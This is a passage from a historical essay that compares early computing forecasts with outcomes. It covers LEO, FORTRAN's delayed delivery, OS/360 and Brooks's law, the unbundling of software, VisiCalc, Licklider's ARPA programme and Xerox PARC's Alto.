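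*Business Week* reported in 1963 that the prevailing opinion in 1950 had been that eight or ten computers would satisfy everyone, but this, too, is a recollection. Now that computers are everywhere, people are more likely to repeat an expert's absurdly low guess than one that was about right, because it makes a better story. The surviving anecdotes therefore probably make opinion around 1950 look more uniformly pessimistic than it was.

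### Teashops and giant brains

J. Lyons, a British catering company that ran a chain of teashops, decided early that computers could do office work. *Early British Computers* reprints dated entries from the project diary of Raymond Thompson, who led the work, so in this case we can follow the company's expectations over time.

In May 1947 Thompson and his colleague Standingford visited Princeton to ask about electronic calculators for offices. Herman Goldstine, who worked there with von Neumann, passed their enquiry to Hartree, who wrote within days to invite them to Cambridge. That October they proposed to the Lyons board that the company help develop such machines commercially. The board gave Cambridge £2,500 and lent Wilkes an assistant for six months. In September 1948 Thompson's team recommended hiring an electronic engineer of their own, "in spite of the fact that EDSAC is not yet working."

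Lyons's machine, LEO (Lyons Electronic Office), was a re-engineered version of EDSAC with the same instruction set. LEO ran a simple test in February 1951 and was doing regular clerical jobs by November, but the company didn't celebrate its completion until December 1953.

Much of the delay came from the equipment for getting data in and out. A scientist might give a computer a few numbers and leave it to calculate for an hour, but a payroll needs a few sums for each of thousands of employees. Lyons had identified this problem by April 1949. In January 1950 an outside supplier, Standard Telephones, promised to deliver the equipment within a year. Lyons gave up on it in August 1953, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was at least 3.6, a little worse than Babbage's for the Difference Engine. Punched-card machines from another firm replaced it.

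Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, expected more than Lyons did. His *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think* (1949) was the first popular book about computers. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a historical essay on computer science and artificial intelligence, Berkeley thought computers would quickly match the human brain and eventually surpass it. He also predicted they would translate languages, recognise speech and provide psychological therapy.

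Berkeley was optimistic partly because he defined a mechanical brain broadly, as any machine that handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. By that definition, thinking machines already existed, and readers could follow his instructions to build one at home with two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper-tape readers. His list of applications was a much better forecast than his timetable, since translation and speech recognition did become reliable but took most of a lifetime to do so.

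By 1953 even people selling computers were talking about using them in offices. In *Faster Than Thought*, Bowden counted a dozen or more working machines in the world and about 150 under construction, mostly in universities and research establishments. He thought they might transform book-keeping and bring about a second industrial revolution that would spare clerks much of their drudgery. He expected this "before long" but gave no date.

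### Five talks on the BBC

In May and June 1951, the BBC invited five British pioneers to talk about computers for about twenty minutes each on the Third Programme, a highbrow radio service whose broadcasts typically reached about 90,000 people. Jones worked from transcripts the BBC made shortly after recording the talks, which are much better evidence than a remembered conversation.

Hartree spoke first, four months before his supposed remark to the salesman. He explained that the new machines were automatic and general-purpose. Most of the recent ones could alter their own stored instructions, but he warned listeners not to regard this as thinking. He agreed with Lovelace that a computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

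Newman said conditional jumps let a computer do a big job from a few instructions. He compared the machine to a train, which "obeys" the points by going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. He was less sure than Hartree about Lovelace's rule, because even a moderately long program could be so complex in operation that its author could not predict the result.

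Turing rejected the usual reading of the rule, arguing that people can give a machine orders without knowing what the consequences will be. He thought it "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains, by which he meant what they could become with suitable programs. He repeated his 1950 forecast that by the end of the century a machine's typed answers might pass for a person's. He did not know how to write such a program, but he expected the process to resemble teaching. A reviewer in the BBC's weekly magazine complained of wanting to put up his hand every few minutes.

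Williams discussed memory almost exclusively. He said that storing half a million digits would take about 500 cathode-ray tubes or delay lines, and that engineers had not reached the ideal even with the help of slower kinds of storage. By his standard, EDSAC had less than 4% of the memory it needed.

Wilkes, who spoke last, described what people were using EDSAC for, with the help of a library of about 150 ready-made subroutines. Its users had applied it to the orbits of minor planets, radio waves in the upper atmosphere, X-ray crystallography and statistics for economists. He had no doubt that exciting developments would come, but pointed out that the machines in operation (presumably he meant the British ones) could be counted on one hand, and none of them could yet play bridge.

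Jones does not quote any of the five on payrolls, invoices, or how many computers the country would need. LEO, a machine based on Wilkes's design, had been running tests in London since February.

### Speed or uses

In 1955 the low British estimates still looked plausible, since Ferranti, the country's largest maker, had delivered at most nine machines. By 1960, according to *Early British Computers*, Britain had about 220 commercially produced computers, and by 1970 about 6,500. A constant growth rate between those years would give roughly 1,200 in 1965, though the real number may have been lower because sales took off only around 1966.

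The table compares the estimates with what happened. The ratio here is the number of machines that appeared divided by the number expected, so a ratio of 1 again means the forecast was correct.

| Estimate | Expected | Appeared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ACE as Britain's only computer, 1946 | 1 | About 220 by 1960 | 220 |
| Hartree on Britain, about 1951 | 3 or 4 | About 220 by 1960 | 55–73 |
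| IBM's planners on the 701, about 1950 | 30 | 19 | 0.6 |
| IBM on its sales trip for the 701 | 5 | 18 | 3.6 |
| IBM on the 650 | 50 | Nearly 2,000 | 40 |

The first two ratios depend heavily on the choice of 1960, since neither estimate came with a date. Even so, the best forecasts are the two for the 701, for which IBM had a specific machine and could name the likely customers. IBM misjudged demand for the 650 because many of the buyers were new to computers. These businesses used punched cards and didn't want to jump straight to a large machine, and the 650 was cheap enough to be an easier first step.

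Hartree is unlikely to have gone wrong by underestimating the speed of computers. He had used ENIAC himself and knew how fast electronic arithmetic was. That knowledge would have lowered his estimate, because a country with a fixed amount of calculation to do needs fewer machines if they are faster. The new Ferranti machine at Manchester, for example, could do so much more than the university required that its staff looked for outside users.

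Hartree wrongly assumed that the amount of calculation was fixed. He overlooked office work, as did the elder Watson, who, his son recalled, thought punched-card machines and giant computers belonged in separate realms. But Hartree's estimate was too low even for science. Ferranti alone sold 68 vacuum-tube computers, 53 of them in Britain, which is at least thirteen times his figure. Until 1959 its customers used such machines only for scientific and technical work. Scientists and engineers found more to calculate once calculation became cheap. There were signs of this at the time, such as an aircraft company Bowden knew of that had doubled its staff of human computers every year since 1947.

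There was also evidence of demand from offices. The American insurer Prudential had signed a contract for a UNIVAC by September 1947, and Hartree had personally introduced Lyons to Wilkes that year. But nobody could have predicted from this evidence when demand would become widespread. Lyons's computer company sold only about 13 of its second model, which it first delivered in 1957, and wider commercial use in Britain did not begin until the early 1960s. Someone who saw the Lyons proposal in October 1947 and concluded that every large office would soon want a computer would have correctly predicted the demand but expected it more than a decade too early.

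## FORTRAN and after: from machine code to general-purpose software, 1949–1979

In 1953 a company that bought a computer still had to write most of its own programs, in machine code or something close to it. John Backus, who was then a programmer at IBM and later led its FORTRAN project, recalled this work in *Programming in America* (1976) as "a black art" that involved only a programmer, a problem, a computer and perhaps a few borrowed routines.

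A single formula shows what the work was like. Peter Sheridan wrote the part of FORTRAN that translated arithmetic, and Sheridan, in *The Arithmetic Translator-Compiler of the IBM FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, uses this example:

((A + B) − C) / (D × (E + F) / G − H + J)

He splits it into six smaller calculations, which must be done in an order that makes each result available before it is used. Many computers of the period did their arithmetic in one working register, the accumulator, and brought in other numbers from memory one at a time. A simplified machine of this kind would need the following orders, where T1 and T2 are spare places in memory.

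| Part of the formula | Orders |
|---|---|
| (A + B) − C | Fetch A, add B, subtract C, store in T1 |
| D × (E + F) / G | Fetch E, add F, multiply by D, divide by G |
| Rest of the divisor | Subtract H, add J, store in T2 |
| Final division | Fetch T1, divide by T2, store the answer |

That makes fourteen orders. A good coder would work out the divisor first, so that (A + B) − C was still in the accumulator for the division. This avoided storing T1 and fetching it again and cut the total to twelve, which mattered if the formula ran a million times.

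In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that early computers lacked index registers, which help a program step through a list of numbers, and built-in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps track of the decimal point. Some had an instruction for AND but none for OR. Programmers used much of their ingenuity to work around these gaps.

### Libraries and the first compilers

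Calculating a square root takes the same steps in every program, so the Cambridge group that built EDSAC saved some labour by writing such routines once and keeping them in a library to be copied. David Wheeler devised a way for any program to use them. Before jumping to a subroutine, the main program put its own location in the accumulator, and the subroutine used that number to construct the instruction that jumped back.

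In 1951 Wheeler, Maurice Wilkes and Stanley Gill published their subroutine library in the first programming textbook. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, IBM used Wheeler's scheme for organising subroutines on the 701. The designers of TAC, an early Japanese computer, copied EDSAC's instruction code so that they could use the routines in the book. Howard Aiken had already thought of subroutine libraries at Harvard, but an account on HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, credits the Cambridge group with first setting standards for one. Programmers could not safely use strangers' routines without agreed rules about where to put the inputs and where to find the result.

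Grace Hopper programmed Aiken's Harvard Mark I, and she asked the chair of a 1978 conference on the history of programming languages to introduce her *Keynote Address* by describing her merely as that machine's third programmer. In the early 1950s she led a team at Remington Rand, the maker of the UNIVAC, that wrote programs to assemble other programs from a library. She called these programs compilers. The first, A-0, dates from 1952, and its best-known successor, A-2, dates from August 1953, according to HOPL's *A-2* entry.

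A-2 fits the modern meaning of "compiler" only loosely. According to Backus, in early 1954 it mainly combined subroutines, and users had to write long, clumsy sequences of instructions to make it do so. It later acquired a more convenient code.

Many people had meanwhile thought of languages closer to mathematics. Knuth and Trabb Pardo, in *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, list ten contributions before FORTRAN, starting with a language that Konrad Zuse finished in 1945. By about 1954, J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT had a working system that accepted simple algebra, and Backus regards it as the first working algebraic compiler. His own group arrived at the idea while knowing nothing of most of this work, which suggests that ideas were not scarce.

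### The case against automatic programming

In 1954 most programmers doubted, with good reason, that a machine could write efficient code. The available systems for "automatic programming" slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Laning and Zierler had designed their system for a memory of only 1,024 cells, and as a result it slowed the Whirlwind computer about tenfold. Backus also blames the doubts on promoters who claimed that their systems had almost human powers of understanding. Programmers who tried those systems found them slow, hard to use and full of exceptions.

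IBM's preliminary report on FORTRAN (1954) shows how much speed mattered by dividing up each dollar a customer spent on an average problem. Analysis and planning took less than 25 cents, and the wages of people coding and debugging took more than 25. Machine time took about 25 cents for debugging and about another 25 for running the finished program.

Suppose a translator eliminated coding and debugging but produced programs that ran *k* times more slowly. The problem would then cost about 25 + 25*k* cents, which is less than a dollar only if *k* is below 3. It would cost $1.50 with a slowdown of five and $2.75 with a slowdown of ten. So for an average problem the doubters were right about the systems they had seen, though a slow translator could still pay for itself on a short job run only once.

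IBM's next scientific computer, the 704, made the problem harder. Earlier machines had spent most of their time in floating-point subroutines, so a translator could handle the rest of the program badly without anyone noticing. If a job had 90 seconds of floating-point work and 10 seconds of everything else, clumsy translation that doubled the 10 seconds would raise the total from 100 seconds to 110. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in its circuits, about ten times as fast, so the same job would take 19 seconds with good code and 29 with clumsy code, over 50% more. Backus thought customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

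### Six months, for more than two years

Backus proposed the project in a letter to his manager, Cuthbert Hurd, in late 1953, probably in December. His argument was economic. A computer centre typically spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal, programmers accounted for half the total and debugging for a further eighth to a quarter, which together made up to three-quarters of the cost of running the centre.

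He could also see that as computers became cheaper, programmers would account for a larger share of the total cost. If the price of the machine halved and salaries stayed the same, the upper figure would rise from 75% to 83%.

Hurd approved the proposal within weeks. By November 1954 the group had designed most of the language and published its preliminary report. That winter Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704, and told them the compiler would be ready in about six months. Most of the audiences didn't believe it would produce efficient programs. They offered almost no suggestions, but one customer, United Aircraft, lent the project a programmer, Roy Nutt. He designed much of the input and output system.

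IBM delivered the compiler in April 1957, 28 months after December 1954, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 4.7. Counting from November or January instead gives 4.8 or 4.5. This is worse than the minimum ratios for Babbage's Difference Engine and for the equipment that Standard Telephones promised Lyons, although FORTRAN was finished.

The group kept estimating that six months remained until they delivered the system, so the estimate was bound to be right eventually. An estimate made in April 1956 would score 2, and the same estimate made in October 1956 would have been perfect. The first dated estimate is therefore the one to score. The repetition was still useful evidence, because by the summer of 1955 the original six months had passed and the group still expected to need six more. An outsider could have stopped trusting the estimate then, without knowing anything about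 compilers.

The six-month figure comes from Backus's 1978 recollections, in which he admits that his memory had misled him before. For years he told people that FORTRAN's algebraic notation came from a demonstration of Laning and Zierler's system. Then Laning sent him a copy of a letter Backus had written in May 1954, which showed that the FORTRAN project was well under way before he saw the demonstration. The delivery date is secure because the operator's manual is dated 8 April 1957. The six-month estimate is less certain, but Backus is unlikely to have invented it because it reflects badly on his own planning.

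### Where the time went

Most of the delay came from the demand for efficient code, which required parts of a compiler that nobody had planned. In February 1955 the group believed the three efforts under way would produce most of the system, but the finished compiler had six sections. Of the three original efforts, one translated formulas, another dealt with loops and tables of numbers, and the third handled input, output and final assembly.

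Tables caused much of the trouble. Suppose a program stores a table of 20 rows column by column. To find the number in row 3, column 5, a simple translator multiplies 4 by 20 and adds 2, because four full columns and two more entries come before it. To find row 3, column 6, it multiplies again, whereas a human coder would just add 20 to the previous position. To use this shortcut, the FORTRAN compiler had to establish that the program was moving through the table in regular steps. The number of cases to consider grew exponentially with the number of subscripts (a table with rows and columns has two), so the group allowed no more than three.

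Good code for these tables needed index registers, and the 704 had only three. Backus suggested that the compiler's loop section generate code as if the machine had an unlimited number, and that later sections fit the program into the real ones. That created two new jobs. Lois Haibt wrote a section that simulated the program's path, choosing at random at each branch, to estimate which parts would run most often. Sheldon Best used her results to assign the three registers so that the busiest parts spent as little time as possible moving numbers around. Late in 1955 the group found that it also needed a section to merge the output of the earlier ones.

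Three of the compiler's six sections had not even been planned when Backus was promising to finish it in six months, so he could not have known how large the job was without first solving the problem.

A less ambitious FORTRAN would have arrived sooner. By the summer of 1956 the compiler produced workable programs as long as they needed no more than three index registers, and United Aircraft was already using part of it. Using that summer as the arrival date lowers the ratio to a little over 3. Backus believed that a compiler that produced inefficient code would have seriously delayed the spread of such languages, and IBM's cost figures support this view.

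Most of the 1954 preliminary report's forecasts about what FORTRAN would do held up much better than the schedule. IBM expected hand-written code to contain between five and twenty times as many characters as the FORTRAN version. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) reported between about 4 and 20 machine instructions for each FORTRAN statement, a different measure but a similar saving. IBM also said that FORTRAN programs would run about as fast as hand-written ones, and they largely did, although Backus later admitted that the claim had rested more on faith than on knowledge. The report's forecast that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate" coding and debugging was badly wrong about debugging. Because the group believed it, the first release was poor at catching users' mistakes.

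### From delivery to general use

David Sayre and Grace Mitchell tried to punch the compiler onto decks of about 2,000 cards for delivery to 30 or 40 customers, but gave up after a whole night produced only one or two decks. One deck apparently reached a Westinghouse laboratory with no label or instructions. The staff guessed what it was and used it to run a test program. The computer printed a message about a missing comma and, after they fixed the comma, 28 pages of correct results. Errors that customers reported kept the FORTRAN group busy until late summer.

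Backus and colleagues describe a programmer who, after a one-day course, wrote a job in four hours using 47 statements. The compiler took six minutes to turn them into about 1,000 instructions. He found one mistake, corrected it and got the right answer. He thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. Backus and colleagues warn that a single case is weak evidence, especially when a system's developers choose it. This one was slightly better than the range they reported for other programs.

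Users' later behavior is stronger evidence. An April 1958 survey of 26 sites with a 704, taken a year after FORTRAN was delivered, found that over half of them used it for more than half of their problems. By that autumn there were about 60 sites, and FORTRAN was producing more than half of their machine instructions. The figures come from Backus, who had a stake in FORTRAN's success, but they describe customers who had been hard to interest in it before it worked. Persuading skeptical programmers took about a year, compared with more than three years to build FORTRAN.

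Backus and his colleagues had expected other companies to make similar systems, but they did not foresee that nearly identical languages would run on other machines. By December 1961, IBM's *General Information Manual FORTRAN* (1961) listed versions for seven IBM computers. With versions for several machines, a program could outlive the one it was written for. FORTRAN III, by contrast, let users mix FORTRAN with instructions for the 704, and it became obsolete along with the 704.

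Memory still limited who could use a compiler. According to a French brochure, IBM's *L'ordinateur 704*, FORTRAN's translator had about 25,000 instructions. At 36 bits each, they would have filled EDSAC's memory nearly fifty times. The smallest 704 couldn't hold them all at once either, so the translator ran one section at a time. Even on the much smaller 1401, FORTRAN needed at least 8,000 positions of memory, according to IBM's *Fortran Specifications and Operating Procedures* (1965).

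FORTRAN opened programming to scientists and engineers, but they still had to specify how to solve a problem. IBM's introductory manual, *Programmers Primer for FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), assumed no knowledge of computers and showed how to solve a quadratic equation in six statements. It also warned that users could not just give the IBM 704 an equation and ask for its roots. They had to supply the formula, and one missing decimal point could ruin the translation.

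### OS/360 and the limits of manpower

McJones notes in *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II* that the 704 had no operating system, so FORTRAN ran on the bare machine. Ten years later IBM was trying to write one operating system, OS/360, for most of the System/360 range, which it had announced in April 1964.

IBM shipped a limited version of OS/360 in 1966, and a version that could run a varying number of jobs at once in 1967. Fred Brooks, who managed the project in 1964 and 1965, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that it was late, used more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and didn't perform well until several releases after the first. He put the work at about 5,000 man-years by the end of 1966. Backus and colleagues had counted 18 man-years for FORTRAN, with an average of about seven people working on it.

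Brooks tells one story that comes close to an experiment. He had to choose who would write the system's specifications. The manager of a ten-person design team said his people could do it properly in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager said his 150 people, who would otherwise have nothing to do, could finish on time. Brooks chose the larger team. It also finished three months late, and he thought the poorer design added a year to debugging.

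Brooks's explanation starts with communication. If everybody on a project has to coordinate with everybody else, *n* people make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and 150 make 11,175. New recruits also need training, which takes time from people who already understand the work. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this rule an oversimplification, and it doesn't apply when the work divides into parts that need little coordination. The FORTRAN group had kept its number of pairs down by giving each section to between one and three people, who agreed with those working on neighbouring sections only on what would pass between the sections.

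In October 1968 about fifty specialists met at Garmisch in West Germany for a NATO conference on software engineering, and many of them spoke of a software crisis. Others objected to the word. Kenneth Kolence, who worked for a software company, said that payroll programs and sorting routines were not in crisis and that the trouble lay with very large systems. His distinction matters for anyone using OS/360 as a reference class, because the delays of a huge operating system are weak evidence of how long a modest program will take.

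The large systems of 1968 support Backus's arithmetic from 1953. Hardware had become much cheaper for a given amount of work, so customers attempted bigger programs, and the shortage shifted from machines to programmers. At Garmisch, Doug McIlroy of Bell Laboratories proposed an industry that would sell standard software components from a catalogue, as electronics firms sold parts. This was in effect a commercial version of EDSAC's library.

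### Software gets a price

A few companies had started selling ready-made programs by then. In 1965 Applied Data Research began offering AUTOFLOW, which drew flowcharts from a customer's code and is usually counted as the first software product. Informatics followed in 1967 with Mark IV, a system for managing business data files, at $30,000 a copy. Both firms had to compete with IBM, which charged its customers nothing extra for software and recovered the cost through the price of its machines.

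On 23 June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for some of its software and services, starting in the United States. It cut its hardware prices by 3% and kept basic operating software free. The US Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit against IBM that January. Given the timing, legal pressure very likely influenced the decision, but it may not have forced it, because IBM had been studying separate pricing before the suit.

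The market therefore needed programs that could each serve many customers, which FORTRAN and System/360 made possible, and customers willing to pay for them, which separate pricing encouraged. AUTOFLOW and Mark IV show that a market could begin without IBM's decision to price software separately. Independent firms grew much faster after that decision, but by then there were also far more compatible machines to sell software for, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the new prices caused.

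### VisiCalc

All of these products still went to organisations with a computer department. In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a business student at Harvard, had the idea for a different kind of program while watching a professor work through a financial model on a blackboard. Each correction meant rubbing out and recalculating a string of other figures. Bricklin designed a program that would recalculate them automatically, and his friend Bob Frankston wrote most of the code. VisiCalc went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979 at about $100.

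The user sees a grid and can put a number, a label or a formula into each cell. If cell A1 holds a price and A2 a quantity, a formula in A3 can multiply them to give the total. When the user changes the price, the program recalculates A3 and anything that depends on it. The formula is about as hard to write as the right-hand side of a FORTRAN statement, but the user doesn't have to write the rest of the program, including the instructions for reading data, repeating steps and printing results, or wait to see the corrected answer after finding a mistake.

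This idea, too, was older than the product. Richard Mattessich, an accounting professor, proposed computerised spreadsheets in 1961 and published a budgeting program in FORTRAN IV in 1964. René Pardo and Remy Landau developed LANPAR, a spreadsheet for shared computers, in 1969. Neither program reached ordinary households or small businesses, because they had no computers to run it.

By 1979 a few thousand dollars would buy a computer that could run VisiCalc. The program needed 32 kilobytes of memory, nearly twice as much as the smallest IBM 704 had, and an Apple II with that much fitted on a desk. In July 1979, three months before VisiCalc's release, the analyst Ben Rosen told readers of his investment newsletter that the program might one day drive sales of personal computers. He had used it himself, which gave him better evidence than most forecasters have.

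### What set the pace

The table counts calendar years from 1948, when the Manchester Baby ran its first program. The last column is a judgement about what most limited each step, and several steps were limited by more than one thing.

| Step | Year | Lag in years | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSAC library published | 1951 | 3 | Shared standards |
| Hopper's A-2 | 1953 | 5 | Memory and programmers' labour |
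| FORTRAN | 1957 | 9 | Hardware, then programmers' labour |
| First packaged product | 1965 | 17 | A market |
| OS/360, first release | 1966 | 18 | Programmers' labour |
| "Software crisis" conference | 1968 | 20 | Programmers' labour |
| IBM's separate pricing | 1969 | 21 | A market |
| VisiCalc | 1979 | 31 | Hardware cost |

These lags were mostly time spent waiting rather than writing software. FORTRAN took a little over three years from proposal to delivery, and VisiCalc took about a year and a half from Bricklin's idea to release. In 1948, knowing exactly how long two people would take to write a spreadsheet program would not have helped anyone guess that the first successful one was 31 years away. A forecaster would have needed to realise that the date depended on the price of memory, and to forecast that price.

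The bottleneck also moved from hardware to people who could write software. In 1948 a forecaster could reasonably have tracked hardware alone. But extrapolating computer speed through 1964 would have led the same forecaster to expect OS/360 to arrive with the machines, and to miss the shortage of people able to build it. Backus foresaw that shortage by breaking down a computer centre's costs and asking which part would not get cheaper.

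Extra money would have had different effects at each step. IBM already gave the FORTRAN group whatever it asked for and did not require a formal budget for five years. More machine time might have saved some months, because in 1956 the programmers were sleeping in a hotel by day to use the computer at night. Starting earlier would have helped less than it seems. A team working from Zuse's or Heinz Rutishauser's published ideas could have designed the language in 1952, but the 704, which made an efficient compiler worthwhile, was not announced until about May 1954. Adding people to OS/360 made things worse, if Brooks is right.

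Packaged software could plausibly have come sooner, since IBM only had to decide to price software separately, and it might have done so in 1965. Packaged software would probably have arrived a few years earlier at most, because customers were only then beginning to receive the compatible machines that gave software companies enough buyers.

Spending more on a program like VisiCalc would have achieved almost nothing in 1969, because its intended customers could not afford a computer. But a rich sponsor could buy expensive hardware for a few users and let them work as if prices had already fallen. Xerox did this for its own researchers with the Alto, six years before VisiCalc went on sale.

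## ARPA and Xerox PARC: a gathering of talent backed in advance, 1960–1984

Xerox built the Alto about thirteen years after Licklider (1960) described the idea behind it. His paper, *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, forecast a close partnership in which people would set goals, ask questions and judge answers, while computers did the routine work.

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours to measure how much of the work was routine. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. One task was to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had defined the noise level in the same way, so he spent several hours making their figures comparable and then a few seconds learning what he needed from them. He admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample.

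His timetable started from an Air Force study group's estimate that machines working alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500," a range so wide that it could hardly be wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early predictions about AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage as conservative for its time.

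Licklider was more precise about the obstacles. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many people would have to share it. Storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits of memory and cost billions of dollars at 1960 prices. Most computer users had nothing better than an electric typewriter to work with, and he wanted a surface on which both the person and the machine could write and draw.

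In the essay, Licklider also thought that in 10 or 15 years there might be "thinking centers" that combined a library with a shared computer, and that fast lines might connect them into a network. He reported that several organisations would happily undertake to build a machine within five years that could recognise 2,000 clearly spoken words. Two or three years earlier, researchers had expected this to take 10 or 15 years. They shortened the estimate because computers were speeding up the study of speech, and because quite a few of them felt that a sophisticated program might recognise words without much knowledge of the subject.

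He did not expect managers to use computers themselves, but VisiCalc's customers did so 19 years later. He thought that a company president would take up the machine only as a hobby and that specialists would operate it in business offices.

### ARPA's computing office

In October 1962 Licklider got public money to spend on his idea. The US Defense Department had founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, hired Licklider to run a group working on military command and control. Licklider turned part of the group into the Information Processing Techniques Office, which paid for basic research in computing.

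To fund an idea, a program manager had to convince only the head of the office and the head of ARPA. The office did not send proposals to other scientists for review. The managers were usually researchers serving two-year terms, so they knew the field. They preferred teams to individuals and tenfold improvements to small ones, and they committed money for several years at a time, which let graduate students finish their doctorates. Unlike the National Science Foundation, they had no duty to spread the money around the country, and they concentrated it on a few strong places such as MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

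In 1965 the office had $15 million to spend, far more than the Navy's research office, which had supported computing since the 1940s. The two worked together, with the Navy often giving a researcher a small contract and ARPA then funding the promising projects on a larger scale. ARPA was therefore not always funding untested people.

Each head of the office could choose a successor, which kept the office's aims steady. Ivan Sutherland, a young specialist in computer graphics, succeeded Licklider in 1964. Robert Taylor took over in 1966 and was followed by Lawrence Roberts.

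### Time-sharing, the mouse and the ARPANET

ARPA began funding Project MAC at MIT in 1963 and had given it $25 million by 1970. Licklider chose MIT because people there were working on many kinds of computing. The project started with a working time-sharing system, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which had been running since 1961. MIT had designed CTSS with a National Science Foundation grant, and it was the first system that let users write their own programs at a terminal. By 1964 it had 24 terminals around the campus. It later had 160, though only 30 people could use it at once.

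Sharing a mainframe made economic sense because of Grosch's law. A mainframe's power rose with the square of its price, so a machine that cost twice as much did four times the work. A machine with *n* times the power therefore cost only √*n* times as much, and *n* people sharing it would each pay 1/√*n* of the price of a separate machine. With 100 users, each would pay a tenth.

By 1967, 20 firms were already competing in a $20 million market for time-shared computing, and by the mid-1970s almost every mainframe on sale offered it. In 1964 Martin Greenberger, who worked on Project MAC, wrote that an "information utility" might make interactive computing as commonplace by 2000 as the telephone. The Council finds his picture remarkably similar to the internet. But most people who went online around 2000 used their own computers, and under Grosch's law people in 1964 had little reason to expect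 that.

At the Stanford Research Institute in California, Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend people's abilities, not to automate them. ARPA and NASA funded his laboratory. According to the Computer History Museum, he had little interest in technical details but was brilliant at inspiring good programmers and engineers to work with him. They built one large system, the oNLine System (NLS), which he presented at a computing conference in 1968. It had windows and a mouse, when most shared computers required typed commands and often let users edit text only by line number. Scientific American's *The Origin of the Computer Mouse* credits NLS with the first successful use of hypertext, in which clicking a link opens another file.

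Taylor's priority at ARPA was networking. The ARPANET, which connected research computers across the country, had four nodes in 1970 and 23 in 1971, and ARPA demonstrated it in Washington in 1972. The original aim of such research was to share computing resources and data. The National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) lists e-mail among the unanticipated results.

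Licklider's dated forecasts can now be scored.

| Forecast in 1960 | Expected | What happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership of person and computer | 1965 | Engelbart presents NLS, 1968 | 1.6 |
| Network of shared computers | 1970–1975 | ARPANET has 23 nodes, 1971 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Recognition of 2,000 spoken words | 1965 | Products for personal computers, 1990s | At least 6 |

The ratio for the partnership depends on which event counts as its arrival. It is 0.2 if writing a program at a CTSS terminal is enough, and 4.8 if ordinary people had to be able to buy such a system, as they could with Apple's Macintosh in 1984. The ratio for speech slightly overstates Licklider's error, because the products of the 1990s handled continuous speech and he had asked only for clear dictation. Still, the older estimate of 10 or 15 years was closer than the one that replaced it.

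The network forecast was the most accurate, though the ARPANET had nothing like the libraries Licklider imagined. He could also help bring it about, because he soon controlled a budget, and Taylor, who shared his vision, later ran the same office. But federal agencies, mainly ARPA, also paid for much of the early work on artificial intelligence, including speech, and the speech forecast still did not come true on time. Engineers in the 1960s already knew how to send data between computers, but nobody knew how to make a machine understand 2,000 words.

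### The Alto

ARPA's computing office lost much of its freedom in the 1970s. After a second term there, Licklider could not choose his successor. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, ARPA's director picked a colonel instead, and the office turned back towards command and control. By then Xerox, the photocopier company, was funding some of the office's best-known researchers at its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had opened in 1970.

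Taylor became associate manager of PARC's Computer Science Laboratory. He knew the leading researchers from his years of funding them, and he used that knowledge to staff it. Bill English, the engineer who had built the mouse with Engelbart, joined PARC in 1971. Taylor also recruited Alan Kay for a neighbouring laboratory. Kay's doctoral thesis, which ARPA had supported, described a computer that non-programmers could use and that would be cheap enough to own "like a grand piano." He later imagined one the size of a notebook.

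The Alto, which PARC built in 1973, gave each user a whole computer with a mouse and a graphical display, though it was expensive and larger than a notebook. Ethernet, a local network, connected it to the other Altos in the building. Its intended users included secretaries, librarians, architects and children as young as five or six. Giving each of them a computer was extravagant by the economic standards of the 1960s.

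The National Research Council's *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative* (1995) gives the best argument for such extravagance. Learning to write software for a new kind of machine takes years, so if researchers start only when the hardware is cheap, everyone else has to wait for the software. Researchers should treat expensive equipment as "a time machine" and start before the price falls. The Council was writing about research in general, but its argument fits the Alto well.

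Figures in the same report show what the time machine costs. For forty years, the computing a dollar could buy had doubled every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, it doubles 5 to 6.7 times in ten years, so the same hardware falls to between about 1/32 and 1/100 of its original price. A company willing to pay 32 to 100 times the eventual price could let its researchers work ten years ahead of the market.

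### Why Xerox gained so little

Xerox never marketed the Alto successfully. In 1979 Steve Jobs of Apple toured PARC and asked his guide, "Why isn't Xerox marketing this?" Xerox began selling the Star, a computer with a mouse, on 27 April 1981, but Poynter (2015) describes it as a commercial failure. Apple used many of the Alto's features in the Lisa of 1983 and the Macintosh of 1984.

The usual explanation, which TIME repeats from the *New Yorker*, is that Xerox's executives did not realise how much their researchers had achieved. That may be true, but the price would have been a problem for any executive. The Star cost $16,500 with software, according to Digital Trends' *The first commercial computer mouse shipped 40 years ago today* (2021). That was several times the price of an Apple II that could run VisiCalc. If customers would not pay for the Star in 1981, they were unlikely to have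 bought an Alto six years earlier.

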